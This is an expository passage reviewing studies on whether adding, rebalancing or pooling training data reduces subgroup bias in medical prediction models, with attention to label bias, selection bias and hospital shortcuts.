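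In practice, a developer would not know the floors and would have to estimate them from the shape of the curve. Errors of 0.15 with 400 patients and 0.125 with 1,600 fit a curve with a floor of 0.10, where the error above the floor shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. They fit a curve with a floor of zero and an exponent of about 0.13 equally well. The two curves predict errors of 0.11 and 0.098 for 10,000 patients, but 0.101 and 0.054 for a million. Even many measurements can leave the floor uncertain. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared several curves of error against model size, each fitted to 128 training runs. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied greatly. Such curves are therefore better for judging whether the next few thousand patients will help than whether a gap would ever close.

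### When the labels are wrong

All of these calculations assume that the labels are correct. Chen and colleagues exclude label bias from their analysis, and Rolf and colleagues warn that the best mix of patients will not serve a group whose labels misrepresent it.

Suppose 20% of patients in each group have a disease, but doctors never diagnose a quarter of the cases in group B. The records then show the disease in 20% of group A and 15% of group B. A model that fits these records perfectly will predict an average risk of 15% for group B. Increasing group B from 1,000 to 100,000 patients reduces the margin of error around that estimate from about 2.2 percentage points to about 0.2, but the estimate remains 5 points below the true rate.

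Testing the model on other patients from the same records would not reveal the problem, because the predicted 15% would match the recorded 15% and the model would look well calibrated in both groups. To find the gap, someone would have to examine a sample of patients from group B whether or not their doctors suspected the disease.

This hidden error affects care. Suppose the missed diagnoses are spread evenly, so the model underestimates every risk in group B by a quarter, and the hospital flags patients in both groups at a threshold of 30%. If two patients each have a true risk of 36%, the hospital flags the one in group A but not the one in group B, whom the model scores at 27%.

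Unequal testing can introduce errors into clinical records. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) describes how patients in one group may get fewer diagnostic tests than equally ill patients in another, so more of their cases are recorded as healthy. More records from the same clinics would repeat this error. More records also would not correct a model that predicts costs instead of illness.

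The example assumes that the model can identify a patient's group. If it cannot, it gives both groups the same blended prediction. When group B makes up 10% of the training data, that prediction is 19.5%, which is nearly right for everyone. If the hospital raises group B's share to 50% to make the data more representative, the prediction falls to 17.5% and becomes less accurate for both groups.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports an experiment very similar to this example. The researchers relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data and tested them against the correct labels. They did this for 11 pairings of an image dataset with an attribute such as age or sex, and also measured how easily a model could identify the group from the image. The AUROC for identifying the group ranged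 from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where this AUROC was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as the AUROC rose.

### Large samples that miss the same people

Records can mislead even when every label is correct, if being ill affects who gets into them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error this causes when someone uses a sample's average to estimate the population's:

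error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ, and ρ is the correlation between a person's value and whether the sample includes that person. If people with an illness are less likely to be in a database, ρ is negative and the database underestimates how common the illness is.

Random sampling keeps ρ extremely small. Without it, ρ need not shrink as the sample grows, and even a tiny value does great damage. Meng shows this by working out how large a random sample would have the same typical error:

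equivalent random sample ≈ f ÷ (1 − f) ÷ ρ²

If a dataset covers half the population and ρ is 0.05, which most researchers would consider negligible, the dataset is worth a random sample of about 400 people. This is true even if that half is about 115 million people, as it was for eligible voters in the United States in 2016. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for stated intention to vote for Donald Trump in a large survey that year. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are also worth a random sample of about 400.

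The same arithmetic applies to medical databases. UK Biobank has about 500,000 members, or 5.5% of those it invited. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of the people invited had some illness, and the correlation between having it and joining was −0.02. The rate among members would be 16.7%, and a random sample of about 145 people would typically estimate the true rate as accurately.

Calculating ρ requires an independent count of the whole population, because the sample contains only the people who were included. Such a count existed for Covid-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of US adults who had received a first dose.

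| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 14 percentage points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4.2 percentage points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its margin of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey showed what Meng calls the big data paradox, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Its margin of error was too narrow to see on a graph, even though its April estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

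Demographic skew of the kind that surveys of medical datasets look for explains part of the error. People with no education beyond high school, who were less likely to be vaccinated, made up 39% of US adults but only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after its adjustments. The Census survey gave extra weight to underrepresented respondents so that its sample matched the population on both education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still 14 points too high. The people who answered probably differed from others of the same race and education in ways the survey did not record, such as their politics or whether they lived in a rural area. A medical database could match the population on every recorded attribute and still have the same problem.

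Axios-Ipsos recruited more carefully and supplied tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. But two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure, so a small sample does not guarantee quality. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to their paper, agrees that large surveys do not solve every problem but objects that Meng's framework does not account for survey errors other than biased sampling. It also argues that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, such as following a trend. Both large surveys, however, also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that in India, too, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate than one with 2,700.

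Meng's formula is about averages, and he left predictions for individuals to a later paper. The formula applies most directly to calibration, which in its simplest form is also about averages. A skewed sample does not always make individual predictions less accurate. If a database underrepresents poor patients but has enough of them to learn from, and the model is given each patient's income, its predictions for poor patients can be accurate. The predictions go wrong when the missing patients differ from recorded patients who have the same inputs to the model, as patients who die before reaching hospital do.

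### Every correction assumes a cause

Jones and Glocker sort the causes of biased datasets into three types, a scheme that goes back to *No Fair Lunch* (2023). In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in different groups. In their example, patients in some places get an ultrasound scan at a later stage of the disease because referral policies differ. In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one group, perhaps because its members have had less access to care. In an annotation disparity, the labels are less accurate for one group. This could happen if a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and makes more mistakes in some languages than in others.

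More patients could help with the ultrasound example, because the training data would include more of the late-stage scans it had lacked. They would not help with the radiology reports, because each new report in a badly handled language carries the same risk of a wrong label. For a difference in prevalence, the right response depends on whether the difference will also exist where the hospital uses the model and whether it would be fair for the model to use that difference.

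A dataset alone cannot show which of these causes is at work. Jones and Glocker argue that opposing causal explanations can fit any dataset equally well, and that a correction or fairness measure suited to one explanation could be wrong for another. They call this the "no fair lunch" problem. One popular correction removes information about group membership from what the model learns. They prove that if future patients exactly resemble those in the training data, this correction either changes nothing or discards useful information. In tests on data without the original bias, the correction helped the disadvantaged group when images clearly revealed group membership, but made predictions worse for both groups when the images did not clearly reveal it.

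Collecting more data is also a correction, and it assumes that the error comes from having too little data. In the example of the missed diagnoses, the records showed the disease in 20% of group A and 15% of group B. If doctors are missing a quarter of group B's cases, the hospital should raise its predictions for group B by a third. If group B really has less disease, the same change would exaggerate its risk. Another 100,000 records from the same hospital would fit both explanations equally well. Examining a few hundred patients from each group, whether or not they had been diagnosed, could show which explanation was right.

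## Experiments that change group shares or labels in training data

Researchers can test some of these explanations without collecting new records. They train the same kind of model on several versions of one dataset that differ in their mix of patients or their labels, then test every model on the same kind of patients.

### The early case for balance

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained a model to score chest X-rays for 14 conditions. They used ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health. They trained the model on sets in which women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images, and tested it separately on men and women. They kept the sets the same size by replacing each woman's image they removed with a man's. They also gave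 both sexes the same number of cases of each condition, so that differences in how common a disease was could not distort the comparison. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

Models trained only on men had a lower AUROC for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When one sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUROC across the 14 conditions was still significantly lower than with an equal mix. Raising its share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference. The general pattern also held in CheXpert, another X-ray collection, and for two other neural network designs. The article gives the AUROCs only in charts, so its conclusions are more about the direction of the differences than their size. The 20 splits also reused many of the same images, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

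Larrazabal and colleagues argued that people who design databases should prioritise diversity, and that regulators should make explicit recommendations on gender balance. Their results support a narrower rule, because performance for a sex suffered only when its share of the training images fell below some point under 50%. Women did about as well with the equal mix as with the all-women set, although the equal mix contained half as many women's images. Women already supply 43.5% of the images in ChestX-ray14, so balancing the dataset might change very little.

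### Gaps that remain after balancing

A model trained on equal shares of two groups can still do worse on one of them if the task is harder for that group. Ferrante and Echeveste explain that breast shadows on a chest X-ray can hide a problem in the lower lungs or confuse the person reading the image, which makes the examination less effective for women. They ask whether a model that does worse for women for this reason is unfair.

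Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested whether breast tissue also explains the gaps in model performance between women and men. They varied the share of women in training data from ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert and found that imbalance was not the only cause, but breast tissue did not account for the rest. The gaps differed strongly between the two datasets, which is hard to explain by anatomy that is the same in both. They concluded that the main causes were specific to each dataset.

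Chest drains in X-ray datasets can mislead models that detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so an X-ray labeled as pneumothorax may show a patient who is already being treated. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that in both collections, models were more likely to classify patients without a drain as free of the condition. The models therefore did worse for patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain, the patients a hospital most needs to find. Including equal numbers of men and women would not stop models from relying on drains.

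Models that read brain scans can also show a gap after balancing. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, cite a study by Klingenberg and colleagues in which a model trained on a sex-balanced set of MRI scans detected Alzheimer's disease markedly better in women than in men. Raumanns and colleagues attribute this gap to physiology. That explanation calls for caution, because the chest X-ray results show that a dataset can create such a gap by itself.

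In an experiment published in May 2026, Raumanns and colleagues trained models to judge whether a skin lesion was malignant. From 35,884 images they built training sets with seven mixes of patients, from all men to all women, but with the same size, balance of ages and proportion of malignant lesions. Every test set had equal numbers of men and women. The standard model had a higher AUROC for men when men supplied 75% or more of the images. It did equally well for both sexes when women supplied 50%, 75% or 95%, and had a higher AUROC for women only when it was trained on no images of men. So women needed more than 25% of the images to match men, while men needed only 5%. Two training methods meant to reduce sex bias helped little when most of the patients were men, which suggests that they could not make up for the shortage of women.

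The results for age were different. Raumanns and colleagues compared three training sets, one weighted towards younger patients, one balanced by age and one weighted towards older patients. The model did best for younger patients every time. In the set weighted towards older patients, about 820 of the 2,348 images (35%) came from people over 80 and about 120 (5%) from people aged 50 or under, so a shortage of older patients cannot explain why the model still did better for younger ones. The balanced set was larger, at 4,120 images, and also contained about 820 images from people over 80. The experiment therefore could not show whether the oldest patients would benefit from more images than that.

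Raumanns and colleagues used only five random splits for each mix and chose not to run significance tests, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The gaps also changed when they applied the models to images from Brazil and Italy.

### When diversity brings something else with it

Sourget and colleagues trained models to detect pneumothorax on X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, using images from only men, only women or everyone. They did not match the number of ill patients in each group, which makes their results on sex harder to interpret.

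| Training data | Images | Images showing pneumothorax | AUROC for men | AUROC for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 86,460 | 306 | 0.794 | 0.802 |
| Men only | 43,625 | 196 | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| Women only | 42,823 | 110 | 0.759 | 0.771 |

The model trained only on men made better predictions for women than the model trained only on women, probably because the men's images included almost twice as many cases of pneumothorax. The number of cases does not explain why the men-only model also did better than the model trained on everyone, which had the most cases. That result might be due to chance, since the test set contained only 50 images of men and 27 of women with the condition.

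The study mainly tested whether measures of a dataset's diversity can predict which training set will produce the best model. Most could not. Scores for the variety of the images, or of details such as patients' age and sex, had little relation to AUROC across five training sets. A score for how closely the training images resembled the test images predicted AUROC better, but a developer needs the test images to calculate it.

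A radiology resident interviewed by Sourget and colleagues named the scanner as the main source of diversity in chest X-rays. Yet a model trained on images from both PadChest scanners seemed to learn a shortcut from the second scanner's data. Only 36 of the 43,413 training images from that scanner showed a pneumothorax (0.08%), compared with 270 of 43,047 from the first (0.63%), so the model could learn that images from the second scanner almost never show one. A model trained without the second scanner's images classified the test set's three cases from that scanner better than the model trained on all the images did. Three cases are weak evidence, but the unequal disease rates make the explanation plausible.

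### When a group's share matters

In *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025) tested several groups and two diseases in the same data. They used Lifelines, a long-term study of 167,729 people in the northern Netherlands, to predict who would develop cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes within several years. They raised one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of people and the number who developed the disease constant. They fault Larrazabal and colleagues for not separating the effect of imbalance from differences in how common a disease is, although the earlier experiment had also matched the number of cases by sex.

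For cardiovascular disease, the AUROC for people over 50 rose until they made up about half of the training data, then levelled off. The AUROC for younger people held steady until older people's share passed 60%, then fell. Changing the mix of men and women, or of people with and without higher education, had no such effect, and the gap in AUROC between men and women was about the same at every mix. For diabetes, no group's share had a clear effect.

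When Vethman and colleagues then enlarged the training set, adding people of any age improved the predictions for diabetes. For cardiovascular disease, adding younger people made a logistic regression worse for older people, but did not harm XGBoost, a more flexible type of model, in this way. In theory, this would happen if risk factors work differently at different ages, because a simple model has to find one compromise for everyone. In that case, changing the model or training a separate one for older people might work better than leaving out the extra records.

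The Lifelines cohort included too few non-Western migrants to show reliably whether ethnic representation matters. They made up 1.3% of participants, compared with nearly 15% of the Dutch population. Every experiment of this kind has the same limitation, because researchers need many patients from a group to measure the effect of leaving them out of the training data.

### The claim that older patients need 192% more data

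In *Disparate Model Performance and Stability in Machine Learning Clinical Support*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2024) compared the youngest two-fifths of patients with the oldest two-fifths in each of seven datasets, so the two groups were equal in size. They presented the remaining gaps as evidence that equal representation is not enough. Hodder and Bandaru, in *AI Bias*, use a figure from this study when they report that closing an age gap would take up to 192% more data from older patients. They blame the gap on the underrepresentation of older people in the training data, but the study does not support that explanation.

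The 192% estimate applies to one diabetes dataset from 1988 with 768 people. The average AUROC was 0.69 for the "younger" group, aged 21 to 23, and 0.65 for the "older" group, aged 33 to 81. Bilionis and colleagues estimated how many more older patients would close that gap by plotting AUROC against the number of patients and extending the end of the curve in a straight line. Such curves usually flatten, so the true number could be much higher.

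Their other estimates for older patients ranged from 5% to infinity, where infinity meant that the curve had already flattened and more data would not help. In two datasets, the younger group needed more patients. Two random samples from the same heart-disease dataset gave 5% and 33%. These estimates are too unstable for the 192% to guide how much data anyone should collect.

### Removing patients and changing labels

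None of these experiments changed the labels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the harm from missing patients with the harm from wrong labels in the same data. They used five non-medical datasets, on topics such as income and credit, and two collections of medical images: ChestX-ray14, with one image per patient, and Fitzpatrick17k, which contains 16,577 photographs from two dermatology atlases. About 14% of the Fitzpatrick17k photographs they used showed dark skin (types V and VI), and the model's task was to distinguish tumours from other skin conditions.

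In one set of tests, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, without replacing those patients. In another, they kept everyone but "flipped" 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative, much as if doctors had missed those diagnoses. They trained each model ten times and measured the gap in sensitivity between the groups. These were the average results, with gaps that differ slightly from the sensitivities because of rounding:

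| Training data | Men | Women | Gap | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| No women, or no dark skin | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 20% of their positive labels flipped | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 80% flipped | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| All flipped | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

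Removing all women from the training data raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06, while flipping a fifth of women's positive labels raised it to 0.09. Removing all examples of dark skin moved the gap from 0.09 to 0.11, which was not statistically significant, while flipping a fifth of the positive labels raised it to 0.16. Removing a group also barely widened the gap in most of the non-medical data. The clearest exception was an income dataset, where removing women raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21. Ceccon and colleagues concluded that label bias is more critical than underrepresentation, which they said researchers overemphasise.

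For women, the sensitivities support that conclusion less well than the gaps do. Women's sensitivity fell from 0.44 to 0.39 when the training data had no women, and to 0.40 when a fifth of their positive labels were flipped to negative. The harm to women was about the same, but the gap was wider with flipped labels because men's sensitivity was 0.49 instead of 0.45. Flipping 80% or more of the labels did far more harm, but few hospitals can be missing that many diagnoses. For patients with dark skin, even mild label bias was clearly worse than complete removal from the training data, lowering sensitivity by 0.08 instead of 0.03.

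Sensitivity also doesn't measure all of the harm from removing dark skin from the training data. Ceccon and colleagues report balanced accuracy as well, which is the average of sensitivity and the share of patients without the condition whom the model doesn't flag. The original model's balanced accuracy was 0.01 higher on dark skin than on light skin. For the model trained without dark skin, it was 0.03 lower on dark skin than on light skin, and the change was statistically significant. Together with the sensitivities, this implies that the false positive rate on dark skin rose by very roughly six percentage points relative to light skin.

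Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets "unbiased", but they mean only that the sets are random samples of the original data, with no bias added. Software extracted the labels in ChestX-ray14 from radiologists' reports, so any mistakes by the radiologists or the software still count as correct answers in these tests. The tests can show the effect of adding more false labels, but the original gap of 0.01 is not evidence that the original model was fair.

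### Whether to leave a group out

Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that omitting a group from the training data may be better than including it with mildly biased labels. They compared the gap when the group was absent with the gap when it was present and 20% of its positive labels were false. For dark skin, omission made the gap 0.05 smaller (standard deviation 0.08). For women, they report that omission made it 0.03 larger (standard deviation 0.03). Neither difference is bigger than the ordinary variation between training runs, and they give no significance test for this comparison.

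The result for women is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the separate tests, the gap was 0.06 when women were left out of the training data and 0.09 when they were included with false labels, so leaving them out should have made the gap 0.03 smaller. Whichever result is right, leaving women out would not have helped them, because their sensitivity was almost the same in both cases (0.39 and 0.40). It was 0.44 with their original labels.

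### How proxy features strengthen the effect

As in the earlier example of missed diagnoses, the harm from false labels falls mainly on the mislabelled group only if a model can identify that group's members. To test how easily a model could do this, Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict the group from the same inputs. Its AUROC was 0.998 for sex in ChestX-ray14 and 0.89 for skin type in Fitzpatrick17k, but only 0.69 for race in Compas, a dataset on whether criminal defendants reoffend.

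When all of women's positive labels were changed to negative, the X-ray model found only 3% of women's cases, but its sensitivity for men did not fall. In the Compas dataset, where race is hard to infer from the inputs, false labels for one group lowered sensitivity for both. Changing the label of every Black defendant who did not reoffend, the positive class in this dataset, reduced sensitivity from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for White defendants. The gap hardly changed, but the model now missed most of the positive cases in both groups.

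To test this explanation, Ceccon and colleagues took two non-medical datasets and deleted the features that best revealed the group, one at a time. As the group became harder to identify, false labels widened the gap less. A developer cannot delete a patient's sex from an X-ray in the same way, and two image collections are too few to separate the effect of proxies from that of their other differences. Jones and Glocker's experiment with 11 pairings of image datasets and patient attributes is better medical evidence, and its results also support the explanation.

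### Do the two main experiments disagree?

Larrazabal and colleagues call for balanced datasets, while Ceccon and colleagues say that the field worries too much about representation. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both studies used ChestX-ray14 and found that models performed significantly worse on women when the training data contained no women.

The two studies differ over smaller shortages of women. Larrazabal and colleagues found a significant loss when women supplied 25% of the images. Ceccon and colleagues removed 80% of the women, leaving a training set that was about 15% women, and found only a nonsignificant fall in women's sensitivity, from 0.44 to 0.42. But sensitivity varied by about 0.04 between runs, so a small loss could easily have gone undetected in ten runs. The designs also differed, because Larrazabal and colleagues replaced the missing women with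 men, while Ceccon and colleagues let the dataset shrink.

Randomly flipping a fifth of women's positive labels to negative would mostly lower women's risk scores without reordering them, so it could reduce sensitivity for women while barely changing their AUROC. Larrazabal and colleagues measured AUROC, so they would probably have missed much of this harm. They did not change any labels, so their experiment cannot show whether a shortage of women's data matters more or less than label bias.

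Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups mainly to test models, and comparing several possible labels before choosing one to predict. They also propose a "Data Bias Profile" to record a dataset's problems, and they warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. Their advice makes sense for sex in chest X-rays, where there are already many images of both sexes. It is less convincing for dark skin, because removing the few dark-skin images in Fitzpatrick17k shows only how much those images contributed. A larger and more varied collection may add far more.

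## Experiments that combine data from several hospitals

A developer who needs more patients from a small subgroup usually has to get them from other hospitals, which have different scanners, staff and record-keeping. Pooling, or training one model on data combined from several hospitals, therefore changes all of these along with the number of patients, whereas changing the mix of patients within one dataset leaves them as they were.

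Developers have good reason to combine data from several hospitals, because a model trained on data from only one can fail badly at another. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* tested seven neural network designs on X-ray collections from four hospitals. Models trained on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 on new images from the same hospital but 0.50 to 0.58 on CheXpert, from Stanford, which is little better than guessing. Models did better across some other pairs of hospitals, and those trained on ChestX-ray14 had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.90 on PadChest.

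### Why a second hospital can make a model worse

In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues tested whether adding a second hospital's images to the training data helps. They used about 650,000 front-view images from the same four collections and nine labels: seven conditions, "any of the seven" and "no finding". For each label and pair of hospitals, they trained one model on the first hospital's images and another on images from both, then tested both models on new images from both hospitals. There are 12 ways to choose a starting hospital and one to add, so the nine labels gave 108 comparisons.

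The researchers judged each model by its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy in the group where it did worst. Adding images from the second hospital lowered it in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). This is surprising because those images came from one of the two hospitals in the test, which made the training data more like the test data. When they kept the training set at its original size, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons, so part of the benefit of adding a second hospital came from having more images.

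However, the four groups in this study are the patients with and without the condition at each of the two hospitals. Compton and colleagues did not compare demographic subgroups, such as men and women or Black and White patients, so the 43% does not measure how often pooling makes a model less fair. The result would matter for fairness if most of a subgroup's patients attended the hospital where the model had begun to miss more illness.

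Compton and colleagues trace the harm to differences between hospitals in how common each condition is. In their data, 9.25% of CheXpert's images show a pneumothorax, compared with 0.31% of PadChest's. In the combined dataset, an image from CheXpert is therefore about 30 times as likely as one from PadChest to have the pneumothorax label, so an image's source helps predict its label even without information about the lungs.

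A model can use this pattern only if it can tell the hospitals apart, which is easy. A network could tell images in MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert from those in ChestX-ray14 or PadChest 99.6% of the time using only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each X-ray. Even models trained only to detect disease learned features that separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals that were not in their training data. A model may therefore learn to raise its scores for the hospital with more disease and lower them for the other, as one seemed to do with PadChest's two scanners.

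Suppose an X-ray shows signs that are ten times as common in patients with a pneumothorax as in patients without one. About half of the patients with such an X-ray would have the condition if pneumothorax were as common as it is in CheXpert, compared with about 3% at PadChest's rate. A model trained on CheXpert alone would estimate a risk of about 50% for a patient from either hospital. If the developer adds PadChest's images and the model learns to recognise which hospital an image came from, its estimate for the PadChest patient drops to about 3%. If both hospitals flag patients at a threshold of 30%, this patient would then be missed, even if the lung has collapsed.

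The lower estimate is better calibrated for PadChest and spares many healthy patients there a false alarm. It also reduces sensitivity, though a lower threshold at PadChest could recover some of that loss. The greater danger is that a hospital's disease rate may change while its images still look the same, for instance if a scanner used for routine check-ups starts serving an emergency department.

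Most of the results fit this explanation. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where results got worse, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the rest. The harm also tended to be greater when the disease was less common at the added hospital. Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart but often harmed the detection of pneumonia. Pneumonia is harder to detect, so models may rely more on clues about the hospital.

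Compton and colleagues tried to remedy this by making the disease rates equal, discarding images without the condition from the hospital where it was rarer. In the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had made the model worse, balancing improved the two-hospital model 45 times, but it beat the single-hospital model only 33 times. In the 61 comparisons where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made the two-hospital model worse 26 times, probably because it removed images. Overall, the balanced two-hospital model still did worse than the single-hospital model in 27% of comparisons.

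### Whether pooling halved the gaps in X-ray models

The main evidence that pooling makes X-ray models fairer comes from three of the same collections. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on each collection separately and on all three combined. For each label, they calculated the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup sensitivity, then averaged these differences across all labels.

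| Training and test data | Images | Average gap by sex | Average gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three combined | 707,626 | 0.045 | 0.215 |
| CheXpert | 223,648 | 0.062 | 0.270 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 371,858 | 0.072 | 0.245 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 0.190 | 0.413 |

The combined data gave the smallest gaps for both sex and age. The combined model's gap by sex was 27% smaller than CheXpert's, 38% smaller than MIMIC-CXR's and 76% smaller than ChestX-ray14's. Its gap by age was 12% smaller than MIMIC-CXR's, 20% smaller than CheXpert's and 48% smaller than ChestX-ray14's. *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) cites these results as proof that pooling halved the gaps for sex, age and race. However, only one of the six reductions is more than half, and there is no result for race because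 only MIMIC-CXR included it.

Solomon and colleagues also conclude that demographic diversity matters more than size. The study cannot support this, because the combined set was also almost twice as large as the biggest single collection. The combined set was less balanced by sex than MIMIC-CXR (44.9% women versus 47.8%), yet the model trained on it had the smaller gap.

Even the smaller reductions may not be due to pooling. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested each model on images from its own collection, so the test patients differed between models. The combined model also predicted only the eight labels that all three collections share, while the others predicted up to 14.

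Chance can also make the gap between the best and worst of five age groups look large when some groups are tiny. Only about 1% of the people in ChestX-ray14 are over 80. For emphysema, the model trained on that collection detected every case in one age group and none in another, a gap of 1.00. A combined test set has more patients in each group, so it would probably show smaller gaps even if the model were no fairer. A convincing test would score all four models on the same patients and labels.

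The model trained on the combined data, which included hundreds of thousands of images, still had an average gap of more than 20 percentage points between age groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also checked whether sensitivity for a subgroup was higher for conditions in which that subgroup made up more of the patients. The link was statistically significant in only six of 33 tests.

These findings do not contradict those of Compton and colleagues, because a pooled model could treat men and women more equally while missing more illness at the hospital with the lower disease rate.

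### Which hospitals to add

Shen and colleagues looked for a way to choose hospitals whose data would improve a model rather than harm it. They used the eICU database, which covers more than 200,000 intensive care stays at 208 US hospitals. They took 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients from each of 12 large hospitals and trained models to predict which patients would die. Adding patients from hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

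Their explanation begins with a lemma, a small mathematical result, about when an added source moves the training data further from the patients the model will serve. Let *d* be a distance between a set of records and those target patients. Suppose a developer adds *m* new patients and ends up with *n* in total. Shen and colleagues use distances for which a mixture is never further from the target than the average of its sources, weighted by their numbers of patients. If *c* is the amount by which the mixture beats that average, then:

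average distance of the sources = d(mixture) + c

Taking the new source out of this average gives an upper limit on the distance of the original data:

d(original) ≤ [n × (d(mixture) + c) − m × d(new)] ÷ (n − m)

The right-hand side is no larger than d(mixture) whenever:

d(new) − c × n ÷ m ≥ d(mixture)

Adding a source that is far enough from the target therefore leaves the training data at least as far away as before. Suppose a hospital has 1,500 patients at a distance of 0.1 from its future patients and adds 1,500 from elsewhere at a distance of 0.5. The average distance is 0.3. If the mixture's distance is 0.25, *c* is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 and the left-hand side is 0.5 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.4. That is more than 0.25, so the condition holds, and the distance has grown from 0.1 to 0.25.

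The condition fails when two sources are skewed in opposite directions. Suppose a model is meant for patients of all ages, but one hospital treats mostly young patients and the other mostly old ones. Each hospital's data may be 0.3 away from the target, while an equal mixture matches it exactly. Then *c* is 0.3, the left-hand side is −0.3, and adding the second hospital's data helps.

The lemma is of limited practical use because it leaves out the benefit of having more patients. A greater distance raises only the upper bound on the model's error, so the error itself may still fall. When a hospital builds a model for its own patients, adding data from almost any other hospital increases the distance, even if that data would improve the model.

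Whether adding data helps also depends on who the model is for. In a test on US census records, Shen and colleagues predicted income in South Dakota from 4,000 local records, then added 12,000 from California. Accuracy in South Dakota fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for four of five types of model. The exception was XGBoost, which had also handled the addition of younger people best in the Dutch heart-disease study. On a test set drawn from both states, the larger training set improved accuracy, so a national model and a local one may need different data.

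To compare hospitals, the researchers trained a simple model to tell one hospital's patients from another's and used its accuracy to score how similar the hospitals were. The less accurate the model was, the more similar they judged the hospitals to be. A sample of 100 patients gave almost the same ranking as 2,000, so a developer could calculate the score before paying for a full dataset. But the score's correlation with the change in AUROC when a model moved between hospitals was only −0.30, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Differences in the hospitals' racial makeup, or in death rates by age, race and sex, did not correlate significantly with that change.

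The similarity score was useful for choosing which hospitals' data to add for hospital 199. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUROC there from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

### Racial gaps in intensive care

Shen and colleagues also measured the gap in accuracy between the racial groups for which the model was most and least accurate. At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals reduced this gap from 0.329 to 0.050, while adding a mixture of data from all the hospitals increased it to 0.414. But at hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals increased the gap from 0.198 to 0.448.

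The accuracies behind these gaps make a pattern seem less likely. At hospital 443, accuracy in the worst group rose from 0.583 to 0.833, which would fit a change from 7 to 10 correct predictions among 12 patients. At hospital 199, it fell from 0.750 to 0.500, which would fit a change from 3 to 2 correct predictions among 4 patients. Accuracy in the best group barely changed at either hospital. Shen and colleagues say that small samples probably explain the result at hospital 199, and the same caution should apply to the improvement at hospital 443.

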